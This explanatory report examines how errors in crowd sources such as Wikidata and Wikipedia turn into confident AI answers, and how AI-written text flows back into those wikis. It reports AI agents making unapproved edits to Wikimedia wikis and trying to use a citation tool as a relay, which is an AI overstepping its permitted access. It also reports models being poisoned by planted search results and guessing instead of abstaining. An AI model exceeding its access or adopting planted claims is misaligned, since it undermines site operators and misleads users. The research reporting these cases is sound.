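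*ClashEval* (2024), by Wu, Wu and Zou, tested what happens when a model can answer a question correctly on its own but is given a passage with a wrong answer. The researchers collected more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records, names and dates, some of them based on Wikipedia pages. For each question, they took a passage containing the answer, changed the answer by an amount ranging from slight to absurd, and gave the altered passage to six models. The models often replaced their own correct answer with the false one in the passage, in some cases more than 60% of the time.

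The models were more likely to accept a value when it was closer to the truth and when they were less confident in their own answer. Both findings suggest that a model is more likely to accept an ordinary wiki error, such as a birth year that is off by one, than an absurd one, especially when it is unsure of the correct value.

A model can't rule out a false report of a recent event from its training data alone. A model trained in 2025 may have learned that Altman was alive then, but he could still have died in August 2026. If a model always favored its training data over a retrieved page, it would not repeat the hoax, but it would also reject true reports of recent deaths, resignations and closures. Telling true reports from false ones requires other evidence, such as news coverage. On August 12, no major news outlet had reported that Altman was dead.

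These experiments used models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But in Luo and Chen's 2026 test, models recommended an invented brand planted in their search results, which suggests that the weakness has not disappeared.

The experiments also begin with the false passage already in place, so they do not measure the chance that a user gets a false answer. That chance also depends on whether the bad entry is live or stored in a copy when the user asks, and on whether the search finds it. Suppose a system always reads the live page and a model accepts 60% of the false claims it finds there. An edit that stays up for 42 minutes is live for 2.9% of the day, so it would affect about 1.8% of the answers given at random times that day. A wrong birth year that stays up all day would affect 60%.

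## How uncertain entries become confident answers

Roku, which makes streaming players, moved its headquarters from Los Gatos, California, to San Jose in 2019. When Li audited Wikidata in 2026, the company's entry still gave Los Gatos. Anyone who opened the entry could look for a date or a source beside the city, but someone who asks an AI system where Roku is based may get a single sentence with no sign of how old the information is.

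Laundering means dropping an uncertain entry's quality signals and presenting the entry as settled fact. A wrong answer counts as laundering only if it came from the entry and the entry carried some sign of doubt. It isn't clear that Roku's case meets either condition.

### What each stage removes

Li's paper doesn't describe the qualifiers, rank or references of the Roku entry. With invented details, a well-documented version could look like this:

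(Roku, headquarters location, Los Gatos) [point in time: 2016]; rank: normal; reference: company filing, retrieved March 2016

A reader in 2026 would see at once that the evidence for the city was ten years old.

Wikidata's full downloads include all of this, but Wikidata also offers a simplified download, called "truthy", made up of triples (item, property and value). According to Wikidata's guide to its downloads, the truthy files contain only the highest-ranked statements for each property of an item, and omit qualifiers and references. Wikimedia's *RDF binding*, the documentation for the export software, states that deprecated statements never appear in them.

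The truthy export therefore uses the ranks to choose statements and then discards them. How well this works depends on what editors have recorded:

| What Roku's item contains | What the truthy export contains |
|---|---|
| Los Gatos only, normal rank | Los Gatos |
| Los Gatos until 2019 and San Jose since 2019, both normal rank | Los Gatos and San Jose, without dates |
| Los Gatos with normal rank, San Jose with preferred rank | San Jose |

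In the last case, the export is better than the full record for anyone who only wants the current city. In the second, it makes a correct record misleading, because a program can't tell which headquarters is the old one. The first case fits Li's description best. The export there loses the date of the evidence, which is a useful clue, but it doesn't remove a warning, because nobody had added one.

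Developers still use the truthy files. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) presents a public database built from them. Programs that query Wikidata directly in the simplest way get the same bare values. They get qualifiers and references only if the developer thinks to request them.

If a developer then turns the triple into a sentence and trains a model on it, more signals disappear:

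| Stage | What the system has | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full download | The statement with its rank, qualifiers and references | Edit history |
| Truthy export | Roku, headquarters location, Los Gatos | References, dates, ranks and lower-ranked values |
| Generated sentence | "Roku is headquartered in Los Gatos." | The identifiers that lead back to the entry |
| Trained model | Slightly adjusted numbers | Any record of which text taught it the fact |
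| Displayed answer | "Roku is based in Los Gatos, California." | The other answers the model could have given, and how likely it found them |

A system that uses retrieval skips the training stage. It still has the text it found and often the page's address, so it can at least link to its source.

The last stage depends on the product. Wikidata supplies data to Google's knowledge graph and to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, according to *Wikidata's Worldview* (Iliadis and Gonzalez, 2025). A knowledge panel can include a link, but a spoken answer gives the listener nothing to click. The paper also cites several studies which found that people trust the information in knowledge panels.

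Some of the lost signals are evidence that an entry is reliable. *Data Work in Memory Institutions* (2025) cites research by Amaral and colleagues, who found most Wikidata references relevant, authoritative and easy to access. When an export omits references, a well-supported entry looks the same as one that somebody typed from memory.

### Turning statements into sentences

Developers convert triples into sentences because language models learn mostly from prose. Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020) did this for the whole English version of Wikidata in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*. Most of them worked at Google, which presented the resulting sentences on its research blog in 2021 as KELM.

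They first needed triples paired with sentences that expressed them. Their software searched the introduction of each item's Wikipedia article for sentences that mentioned the value of one of the item's triples. It found a match for 16.1 million of 45.6 million triples.

The researchers then trained T5, a Google language model, to write a sentence from a set of triples. At first it copied Wikipedia's patterns too closely. Wikipedia usually gives a person's birth, death and occupation together, so when the researchers supplied only the two dates for the professional wrestler Neff Maiava, the model called him "an Albanian actor". A short second round of training, on a small dataset whose sentences matched their triples exactly, reduced such inventions.

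To produce the final text, software grouped up to five triples about the same item, favoring kinds of facts that often appear together in Wikipedia. T5 wrote a sentence for each group. Another model scored how well each sentence matched its triples, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring 1%. This left about 18 million sentences covering 45 million triples.

People rated the sentences for 200 of these groups on a scale of 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.36 for meaning and 4.60 for fluency. But the meaning score only measures whether a sentence matches its triples. "Roku is headquartered in Los Gatos" would deserve a 5 because it matches the entry. The automatic filter had the same limit, and no step compared the facts with an outside source.

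Some of KELM's sentences include dates. The researchers turned qualifiers into extra triples, so the model could write that a footballer called Edu "played for Tigres UANL between 1978 and 1983". This only works if an editor has entered the dates, and the grouping method doesn't guarantee that a date ends up in the same sentence as the fact it limits. The paper doesn't mention ranks or references, and neither fits naturally into a fluent sentence. T5 had no information from which to produce a phrase like "according to a 2016 filing".

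Converting a triple into an English sentence also adds a claim about the present. A triple has no tense, but the sentence needs a verb, such as "is headquartered". If the entry rests on evidence from 2016, the sentence goes beyond its source, even though every word seems to match.

Shakeri and Agarwal (2021) wrote in *KELM*, Google's announcement, that knowledge graphs "are factual in nature" because their information usually comes from more trusted sources, and because filters and human editors remove what is incorrect. This may be a fair comparison with random web pages, but it is a weak reason not to check individual entries, since the editors it relies on had not updated Roku's headquarters seven years after the move.

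KELM shows how the conversion works, but it does not show that current AI systems learned from KELM. Search Engine Journal noted that Google had not said whether it was using KELM.

### Whether models weigh the source

Suppose a system retrieves the generated sentence about Roku and Los Gatos, along with Roku's own description of its San Jose campus, which also covers public transit and subsidized lunches. A careful person would trust Roku about its location, even if the generated sentence is neater.

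*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested how models handle such choices. The researchers collected real web pages that gave conflicting answers to contested questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They looked at which features of a page correlated with the model adopting the page's answer, then edited pages to see what changed.

How closely a page matched the question mattered much more than stylistic features such as scientific references, which can make a text look credible to people. Adding a single line at the top saying that the text was about the question made a page win substantially more often, even though the line contained no evidence.

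This is a bad sign for the Roku example, because a sentence generated from a triple answers a question about as directly as text can. But the experiment used models from 2024 or earlier and questions still in dispute. A model could do better with a company's address, where one source has obvious authority.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) looked at confidence. It compared how sure models were of an answer with and without evidence. If H is the answer and E is the evidence, helpful evidence should produce

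P(H | E) > P(H)

which means that the answer should seem more likely once the model has read the evidence. Every model passed this test when the researchers supplied evidence that supported the correct answer. When the evidence conflicted with the answer, confidence was low, which the paper takes as a sign that the models were not simply adopting what they read. That is encouraging, but a stale entry doesn't present itself as conflicting evidence. If it is the only passage the system finds, it looks like support.

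The study also varied how recent the evidence was and whether it came from a credible source or an anonymous online post. A model would need these two details about the Los Gatos sentence, but the truthy export contains neither.

*ConflictScore* (2026) measures how models handle documents that disagree. In one of its tests, a model reads several web documents and picks one of two answers. If its main claim conflicts with some of the documents, a second prompt points out the conflict and asks it to consider each source's quality, recency and credibility rather than simply side with the majority. A model can only do this if the text includes a date and a source. Given two sentences with neither, one naming Los Gatos and the other San Jose, it has to rely on what it learned in training.

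The first prompt in that test also requires the model to reply with a single letter, which leaves no way to indicate that the evidence is evenly balanced. Many products restrict answers similarly, for example by asking for one value to fill a field, so some of the apparent confidence comes from the format.

Instructions don't reliably solve the problem, as Luo and Chen found when they told models to be skeptical.

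### How often models guess

A model that has no good information can decline to answer or guess. A guess usually reads just like an answer the model knows, so the share of guesses affects how far users can trust a confident tone. Li measured it for obscure facts as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals)

The results varied widely, even among models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller version guessed on 98% to 99% of the questions they couldn't answer correctly, but the small models in the later GPT-5 family did so on 3% to 4%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed on 10% and Gemini 3 Flash on 35%. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%.

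Some newer models still guess often. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The company's figures in late October were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Li's test used different questions, so the Claude figure doesn't prove that Anthropic's models have become less careful since then.

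These percentages cover only the questions a model can't answer correctly, so they differ from its overall error rate. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, instead of abstaining, is wrong on 5.9% of all questions. If another model answers 40% correctly and gives wrong answers to only 11% of the rest, it is wrong on 6.6%. The second model abstains on a larger share of the questions it can't answer, but it makes slightly more errors because there are six times as many of them.

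Caution can also lower a model's accuracy. On one of Li's harder levels, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Over the whole test, the newer model's accuracy was 51.1% and the older one's was 72.6%. Li suspects that the newer model could have correctly answered many of the questions it refused, though the test can't prove this.

Guessing could also explain a confident error that seems to come from an uncertain entry. When a model gives the wrong city, it may have copied it from somewhere or made it up.

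### Copied errors and invented ones

One way to tell is whether the answer repeats a mistake specific to the source. Roku allows a small test of this.

*LLMpedia* (2026) describes a project in which language models write encyclopedia articles from memory. In LLMpedia's *Roku*, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini put the company's headquarters in "Los Gables, California", a place that doesn't seem to exist. The same model gave San Jose in a second article about the company, *Roku, Inc*. The versions of *Roku* written by Meta's Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3.2 also give San Jose, which is correct according to Roku's *Our offices*.

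Three of the four articles were correct, and none repeated Wikidata's outdated entry. "Los Gables" may be a garbled version of Los Gatos, which starts with the same five letters, rather than a pure invention. If the model had partly learned the city's name, it is unclear whether it did so from Wikidata or from an old news story.

The display gave readers no way to tell which of the four articles to doubt. "Los Gables" appeared in a fact box in the same style as the correct city in the other articles, and all four carried the same notice that they might contain inaccuracies.

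Even an answer of "Los Gatos" would have been poor evidence of copying from Wikidata. The city was correct until 2019, and many older documents give it. Other errors from Li's audit would be more revealing. Suppose that one in ten of a model's wrong answers comes from Wikidata. The chance that a particular match was copied then depends on how likely the model was to make the same mistake without Wikidata:

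| Wikidata's wrong value | Assumed chance that a wrong answer matches it without copying | Chance that a match was copied |
|---|---|---|
| Los Gatos as Roku's headquarters | Close to 1, because old documents agree | 10% |
| 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, instead of 2017 | 1 in 9, if the model guesses among ten years and misses the right one | 50% |
| The foundry Susse Frères as the creator of Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I* | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |

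The chances in the middle column are illustrative, and the last may be too low, since a museum page that mentions the foundry could also mislead a model. But they show why a stale entry makes a bad test. It was once true, so its value usually appears in many places on the web. An odd error that appears in only one place works much better, just as mapmakers have used invented streets to catch people copying their maps.

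Few studies apply this check to errors that were already in a crowd source. Experiments such as *PoisonedRAG*, and Luo and Chen's test with an invented brand, use a distinctive falsehood, so a match is strong evidence of copying. But because the researchers planted the falsehoods themselves, these studies show that models can copy an error and don't measure how many of their everyday errors are copies. Willison traced the invented *Encanto* sequel to a fan wiki, which is good evidence for a single case.

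Li's audit incidentally includes a small test of natural errors. Li corrected the answers to a few questions, and none of the six reference models had given Wikidata's wrong value for any of them, so they had not absorbed its mistakes.

However, Li audited only the three hardest levels, which made copied errors harder to find. If several models had learned an error from Wikidata, their answers would have matched the answer key, the question would have looked easy, and the audit would have missed it.

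If most errors came from a common source, models from different companies should often give the same wrong answers. On Li's obscure questions they did so only about 2% of the time, compared with at least 30% for models built on a shared base. This suggests that most wrong answers to such questions are inventions, or at least not copies from one widely used source. But this comparison could miss some copied errors too, because Li took many of the correct answers from Wikidata. An answer that repeated an undetected Wikidata error would have counted as right.

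Giordano and Razniewski isolate invention more directly. Their benchmark includes 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", and they count the facts a model states about them, which should be zero. No entry about the strait exists to copy, so a model that gives its length or location must have made the answer up or borrowed it from something else.

Models may also leave out more facts than they get wrong. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a follow-up to the encyclopedia project with about 1.3 million articles by three families of models, concludes from a sample of claims that the main failure is "silence, not error". This finding applies to models that choose which facts to include, but a model asked where a particular company has its headquarters has to answer, guess or refuse.

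No published study seems to have counted how often current models repeat errors found only in Wikidata. There is good evidence of what the software discards, but without such a study, the share of wrong answers caused by this laundering is unknown.

### The case for using the entries anyway

Looking things up in crowd data can make answers considerably more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with REALM, an early Google model that searched Wikipedia before answering. They added the KELM sentences to the text it could search:

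| Test | Accuracy with Wikipedia only | With KELM sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people typed into Google | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| WebQuestions, a set based on a knowledge graph | 40.8% | 43.9% |
| Birth dates | 49.1% | 76.8% |

The gain for birth dates is striking given that KELM was only about a seventh the length of Wikipedia. Adding the raw triples raised accuracy only to 71.6%, so turning them into sentences helped too. Accuracy rose even with the quality signals removed, because most of the birth dates were presumably right to begin with.

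Two things limit the result. The birth-date questions came from Wikipedia, so the test measured agreement with one crowd source and can't show how often both sources were wrong. KELM was also a poor substitute for full articles. When the researchers removed Wikipedia and left only the KELM sentences, accuracy on the Google questions fell to 22.6%.

The benefit should also differ by kind of fact. In Li's checks, Wikidata was reliable about where rivers end and very unreliable about headquarters. A system loses almost nothing by dropping the date from an entry about a river's mouth, but the date may be the most useful part of an entry about a headquarters.

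Stating a fact without hedging isn't a fault in itself. A printed encyclopedia from 2018 would have put Roku in Los Gatos without qualification, and its owner could not have updated it. Wikipedia's infoboxes do much the same. If every sentence came with a warning, readers would soon ignore the warnings, including the ones that mattered. But a printed encyclopedia has a publication date, and a Wikipedia article has footnotes and an edit history. AI answers include such information only if the system adds it.

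Citations are the usual way to give readers the details that an export removed. If an answer about Roku links to the Wikidata item, the link restores nearly all of them, including the rank, the reference and the history. A link to another website that copied the city from Wikidata restores much less, and it can make the claim look independently confirmed.

A citation only helps a reader who opens it, and few seem to. Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits to results pages that had one (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). Many of those searches probably didn't need checking, and people may be more careful about a medical question than about a company's address. The study didn't cover chatbots, and Google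 has changed its search pages since.

Citations can be useful even when few readers click them, because one attentive reader can correct an entry for everyone. If 10,000 people see a wrong answer and 1% open a link, about 100 people could notice the problem. At the same rate, if only 50 people ever ask about an obscure entry, there is about a 61% chance (0.99^50) that none of them opens a link.

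## AI-written material returning to crowd sources

A citation is independent evidence only if the cited page got its fact from a separate source. Suppose a sports blogger asks a language model when a minor footballer was born, gets 1987 instead of 1988, and publishes it. A Wikipedia editor who needs a source for the birth year finds the blog and cites it. The footnote makes other editors less likely to question the year. The next model trained on the article gets another copy of the error, and a chatbot that searches the web finds two pages with the same wrong year.

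### How an error acquires a source

This kind of circular sourcing is older than chatbots, and the cartoonist Randall Munroe named it "citogenesis" in 2011. In July 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say it was also called a "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. British newspapers and a university press book later used the name. By May 2014, when The New Yorker told the story, Wikipedia's article cited a 2010 Telegraph piece as evidence for it.

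The dates show that the sourcing is circular, because the Telegraph piece came out two years after the edit and nobody seems to have used the name before Breves did. A person can check this in the article's edit history, but a model given only the article's text has just the claim and a newspaper citation supporting it.

In September 2023, the question-and-answer site Quora displayed an AI-written answer saying that a person could melt an egg on a stove or in a microwave. Ars Technica reported that Google was showing this answer at the top of its search results. The error began with a model and entered a site where the public posts answers, and a search engine then presented it as fact. The loop was incomplete because no editor had cited the answer in an encyclopedia.

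Chatbots can also skip the website, because they supply a claim and a footnote together. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings students and other newcomers to Wikipedia, checked 3,078 new articles from its programs with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, all from after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 reading the flagged articles. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of them cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two thirds cited real, relevant sources for claims those sources didn't contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

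Such a claim may still be true, but its footnote doesn't support it. A program that treats references as a sign of quality would rate it above a claim honestly left without one.

AI text can then spread from one editor to another. In the second half of 2025, Pangram flagged a few drafts because newcomers had started them by copying an AI-written section from an existing article.

### How much of Wikipedia AI has written

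Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. Detectors sometimes flag human writing, so the researchers first tried them on 2,965 articles from before March 2022, when few people wrote with language models. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of these older articles. At that setting GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36%. The estimate is the difference:

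5.36% − 1% = 4.36%

The two detectors flagged 39 (1.3%) and 31 (1.0%) of the older articles, so the true difference could be closer to 4%.

Binoculars flagged 96 of the new articles, and both detectors flagged 45. If they had flagged articles independently, they would have had about five in common. No older article was flagged by both. This is good evidence that the detectors were detecting a real feature of the new articles, though that feature was sometimes machine translation.

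Brooks and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because they did not measure how much AI text the detectors missed. That amount could be large. *WETBench* (2025), a test of detectors on Wikipedia text, found that AI text written for a specific editing task resembles human writing more closely than AI text written from a topic alone does.

The flagged English articles had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles in general, and about a fifth as many links relative to their length. The researchers read the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged. Eight promoted a business, website or other organization, and eight pushed a political view. One user changed the listed outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", and within an hour created a new article, "Uprising in Dibra (1920)", whose infobox gave the result as "Albanian victory". Volunteers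 later deleted the new article. Other flagged articles were well structured and well cited, and were apparently written by people who knew their subject and used a model to help with the writing.

These figures are more than two years old. A newer series covers only Wiki Education's students, whose flagged share peaked in the spring of 2025. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), it had fallen to just above 10% by mid-2026, after staff began emailing people whose text Pangram flagged. The two series aren't comparable, because most of the students' flagged text was in drafts and exercises that never became articles. In the fall of 2025, only 5% of participants triggered an alert on a live article, while Wiki Education had expected 25% based on earlier trends.

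Wiki Education's programs supply about 19% of new active editors on the English Wikipedia, but these editors get training and warnings that other newcomers don't. The organization also has no good way to measure how much AI-written text Pangram misses. None of these studies gives the AI-written share of Wikipedia as a whole, which is probably much lower than the share among new articles because most articles are older than ChatGPT.

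The websites that editors cite have changed faster. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages and corrected for the detectors' false positives and false negatives. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from near zero before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred best-connected domains, which include Wikimedia's sites, and 27.5% on the least connected ones, such as those of small businesses and local organizations. An editor looking for a source on an obscure person or shop often has only pages from these less connected domains. AI text isn't necessarily wrong, but an editor can't tell whether its author checked the facts or took them from a model.

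Detectors of AI-written text don't work on structured data because they look for patterns in prose. One of them, Pangram, often made mistakes on bibliographies and outlines, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. A birth year in a Wikidata statement or a closing time in an OpenStreetMap tag has no writing style, so it looks the same whether a person found it in a book or a chatbot invented it. The share of such entries that came from models is therefore unknown.

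### What the rules allow

English Wikipedia first barred editors from using language models to write new articles from scratch. On March 20, 2026, its editors adopted a broader rule that also covers text added to existing articles, as Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that the change followed months of debate. Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2.

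The rule has two exceptions, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, if they know the source language well enough. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that German Wikipedia adopted its own ban in February with the support of almost two thirds of voters, and that it also allows AI for translation, finding errors and research.

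AI translation can introduce false citations, just as original AI writing can. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays translators a monthly stipend to produce Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. The editor Ilyas Lebleu checked a draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family and found that the book page cited for the family's origin did not mention the family. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes other translations with swapped sources or unsourced additions.

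Wikipedia's editors decided to block any of the association's translators who received four warnings for unverifiable content within six months and then added more. They did not ban the association's work. The association's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, acknowledged that errors occur. He said translators must check their text against the cited sources, and that a second model would now compare each draft with the original article.

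Wikidata and OpenStreetMap rely mainly on older rules about automation. Wikidata requires bot operators to get approval, and OpenStreetMap asks mappers to discuss and document bulk edits in advance. These rules don't cover where a value came from, so they don't stop a volunteer from typing in a single date that a chatbot supplied.

OpenStreetMap also has an accepted way to add AI suggestions. The editing program Rapid shows roads and buildings that software has detected in aerial images, and a mapper decides whether to add each one. Meta trained its road detector partly on OpenStreetMap's roads, so this is also a loop, with the mapper's decision as the check. The mapper can compare a suggested road with the image, which is easier than checking a footnote against a book.

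Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, opposes letting AI edit articles directly. In June 2026 he told the news agency AFP that newer models invent facts less often but that the problem remains very serious, according to IT之家's *维基百科联合创始人：AI幻觉依然严重，不会让AI直接参与内容编辑* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. He suggested that AI agents could instead alert editors to minor news they might miss. Wales sits on the Wikimedia Foundation's board, but each edition's volunteers write its editing rules. The same report says that human visits had fallen by 8% while visits by AI companies' bots had increased. This shift also matters for accuracy, because bots copy errors such as wrong dates without correcting them.

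### Edits by AI agents in 2026

A ban depends on people following it or on volunteers noticing when they don't. Editors banned one AI agent from Wikipedia in 2026. Its operator, whom Gizmodo identified as Jacobs, called the ban an overreaction and objected to editors' attempts to stop the agent with a "killswitch" and find out who ran it.

On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits to its wikis by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that "almost all" were test edits in sandboxes, which are practice areas. None appeared on pages that general readers see. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

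A few of the edits changed the settings of a tool that helps editors create citations. The foundation believes the agents were trying to use the tool as a relay to fetch data from other websites, so these edits were apparently not an attempt to plant false references. Other agents tried and failed to do the same with a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

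The incident shows that agents could edit the wikis without approval, but it is not evidence that they put errors into articles. The foundation is partly concerned about what else could have happened. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, quotes its technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, on the "difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". An agent that changed one plausible date at a time would be harder to trace than one that left test edits in a sandbox.

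### Wikipedias with few speakers

English Wikipedia has many editors to enforce its rules, and its text is a small part of what an English-language model learns from. For languages with few speakers, Wikipedia can be the largest collection of text online, so a translation program may learn much of the language from it. If people then use that program to write more articles, the program's mistakes become training examples for its next version.

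In September 2025, MIT Technology Review described this problem in the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic, had taken over the edition about four years earlier, when it had some 1,500 articles. People who didn't speak the language had written nearly all of them, and a growing number appeared to be pasted from machine translators. One article gave Canada's population as 41. Wehr deleted almost everything, but AI-written nonsense kept arriving, and in 2025 Wikimedia's language committee agreed to his request to close the edition.

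Many of the 1,500 articles were written by people with a poor grasp of Greenlandic, so the figure is not a count of AI text. The magazine reported rough estimates for other languages. Volunteers in four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. When the magazine checked the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, it found machine-translated passages in more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences.

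A person can do similar damage without AI. In August 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on the Scots Wikipedia, a third or more of the edition. Many were in English with altered spelling. Volunteers deleted most of them, and the edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021. A model trained on a copy made before the cleanup would have learned the teenager's version of Scots.

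Larger editions also contain a lot of automatically generated text, most of it older than chatbots. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that software generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that one user generated over a million in Egyptian Arabic. Such programs typically insert values from a database into fixed sentences. They don't invent facts as a chatbot can, but they copy the database's errors into the articles.

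### What research on model collapse implies

Training a model on the output of earlier models can make it worse, an effect known as model collapse. In the best-known demonstration, published in *Nature* in July 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. But the damage was minor when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models did not collapse when each round added AI text to the original data instead of replacing it.

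Wikipedia is closer to the second situation, because new articles join millions of older ones. It also has editors who remove some of the bad text, a safeguard these experiments did not include. So the research gives little reason to expect that AI text will soon make models trained on the English Wikipedia incoherent. It is less informative about errors in individual facts, since a model can write well and still give the wrong founding year for a college.

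A simple calculation shows what the spread of factual errors depends on. Suppose AI writes a share a of the entries in each round and people write the rest, with an error rate of h. The AI repeats the previous round's errors, at rate e, and adds its own at rate m. Editors then correct a share f of the AI's errors. The new error rate is

(1 − a)h + a(1 − f)(e + m)

With invented values of 3% for h, 10% for m and a starting error rate of 3%, the results are:

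| Share of entries written by AI | Share of AI errors corrected | Error rate after one round | Error rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 60% | 50% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| 60% | 0% | 9.0% | 18.0% |

The calculation exaggerates the speed of the change because it replaces every entry in each round. But it shows that the loop adds almost nothing when AI writes few of the entries, and that correction matters much more when AI writes most of them.

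The hardest value to estimate is f. Wiki Education's staff said that most of the edits they reverted had looked acceptable until they opened the cited sources, so editors who remove text because it sounds like a chatbot may catch only the careless cases. When the staff proposed deleting some of the worst articles, other editors canceled several of those proposals. In the Greenlandic edition, where Wehr thought that perhaps only one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed, f was probably close to zero until he arrived.

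## Detecting and containing bad entries

Wikidata receives far more edits than volunteers can read, so software scores edits by how likely they are to be bad. Volunteers can then start with the most suspicious ones.

### Graph2Text, a detector for Wikidata

Early detectors looked more at who made an edit than at what it said. *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2016) proposed a detector with 47 features. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) presented the approach behind ORES, the Wikimedia Foundation's own system, which uses far fewer. ORES relies mainly on facts about the edit and its author, plus a few simple checks, such as whether the edit changed a date of birth, but not whether the new date is correct.

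Trokhymovych and colleagues designed Graph2Text to replace ORES. It processes an edit in four steps:

1. Software compares the item before and after the edit and lists everything the editor added, removed or changed.
2. It replaces Wikidata's ID numbers with English names, which turns each change into a short text. The prank on Bulgaria's anthem would read roughly as "change: Bulgaria, anthem, Despacito".
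3. A multilingual version of BERT with about 178 million parameters scores each text, and the software averages the scores.
4. A second, simpler model combines that average with facts such as the age of the editor's account, and estimates the probability that someone will revert the edit.

The language model is small because the Foundation's servers had no graphics processors for this work in early 2025 and the system had to keep up with every edit.

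Trokhymovych and colleagues trained Graph2Text on 4.2 million edits and tested it on 645,000 from the following three months. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen bad edit higher than a randomly chosen good one. Graph2Text got 0.924, where guessing would get 0.5. To find 99% of the reverted edits, a volunteer would have to read 29% of all edits with Graph2Text and 55% with ORES.

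Reverts are an imperfect standard, so an experienced editor also judged 1,000 of the test edits. On the 755 where the editor reached a verdict, Graph2Text scored 0.932, and the interval for ORES was 0.879 to 0.892.

Graph2Text was still trained on reverts, so it learned to detect the kinds of edits that volunteers notice. If nobody reverted a birth year that was off by one, the training data labeled that edit as good. The system also doesn't process changes to qualifiers or ranks, so its language model would receive no input if a vandal altered the end date of a marriage or marked a false value as "preferred". It beat ORES by more on English text than on text in other languages.

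### What detection costs newcomers

Account age and similar facts make the detector more accurate, but they also count against honest people who have just arrived. Trokhymovych and colleagues compared ORES, Graph2Text and a version that ignored the editor and judged only the content:

| | ORES | Graph2Text | Content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate without an account, relative to registered editors | 5.69 times | 4.43 times | 2.07 times |
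| Flag rate for new registered editors, relative to experienced ones | 1.37 times | 1.24 times | 1.08 times |
| Difference in AUC between new and experienced editors | −0.193 | −0.096 | −0.027 |

Some of the difference in flag rates is justified, because people without an account make more bad edits. It is more worrying that ORES is much worse at telling good edits from bad ones when the editor is new (last row). Graph2Text halves that gap, and the content-only version nearly closes it. The researchers chose Graph2Text anyway because it was more accurate overall.

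Research has found that reverting newcomers' edits discourages them from staying. If a newcomer's edit is wrongly reverted, the crowd source can therefore lose the corrections that person would have made later, and accuracy scores don't measure that loss.

### Why most flags are wrong

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, because vandalism is rare. Let p be the share of edits that are vandalism, r the share of vandalism the detector catches, and f the share of good edits it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is

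pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 0.2% of edits are vandalism, and a detector catches 90% of it while flagging only 1% of good edits. Out of 100,000 edits, 200 are vandalism and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 998 of the 99,800 good edits. Only 180 of its 1,178 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

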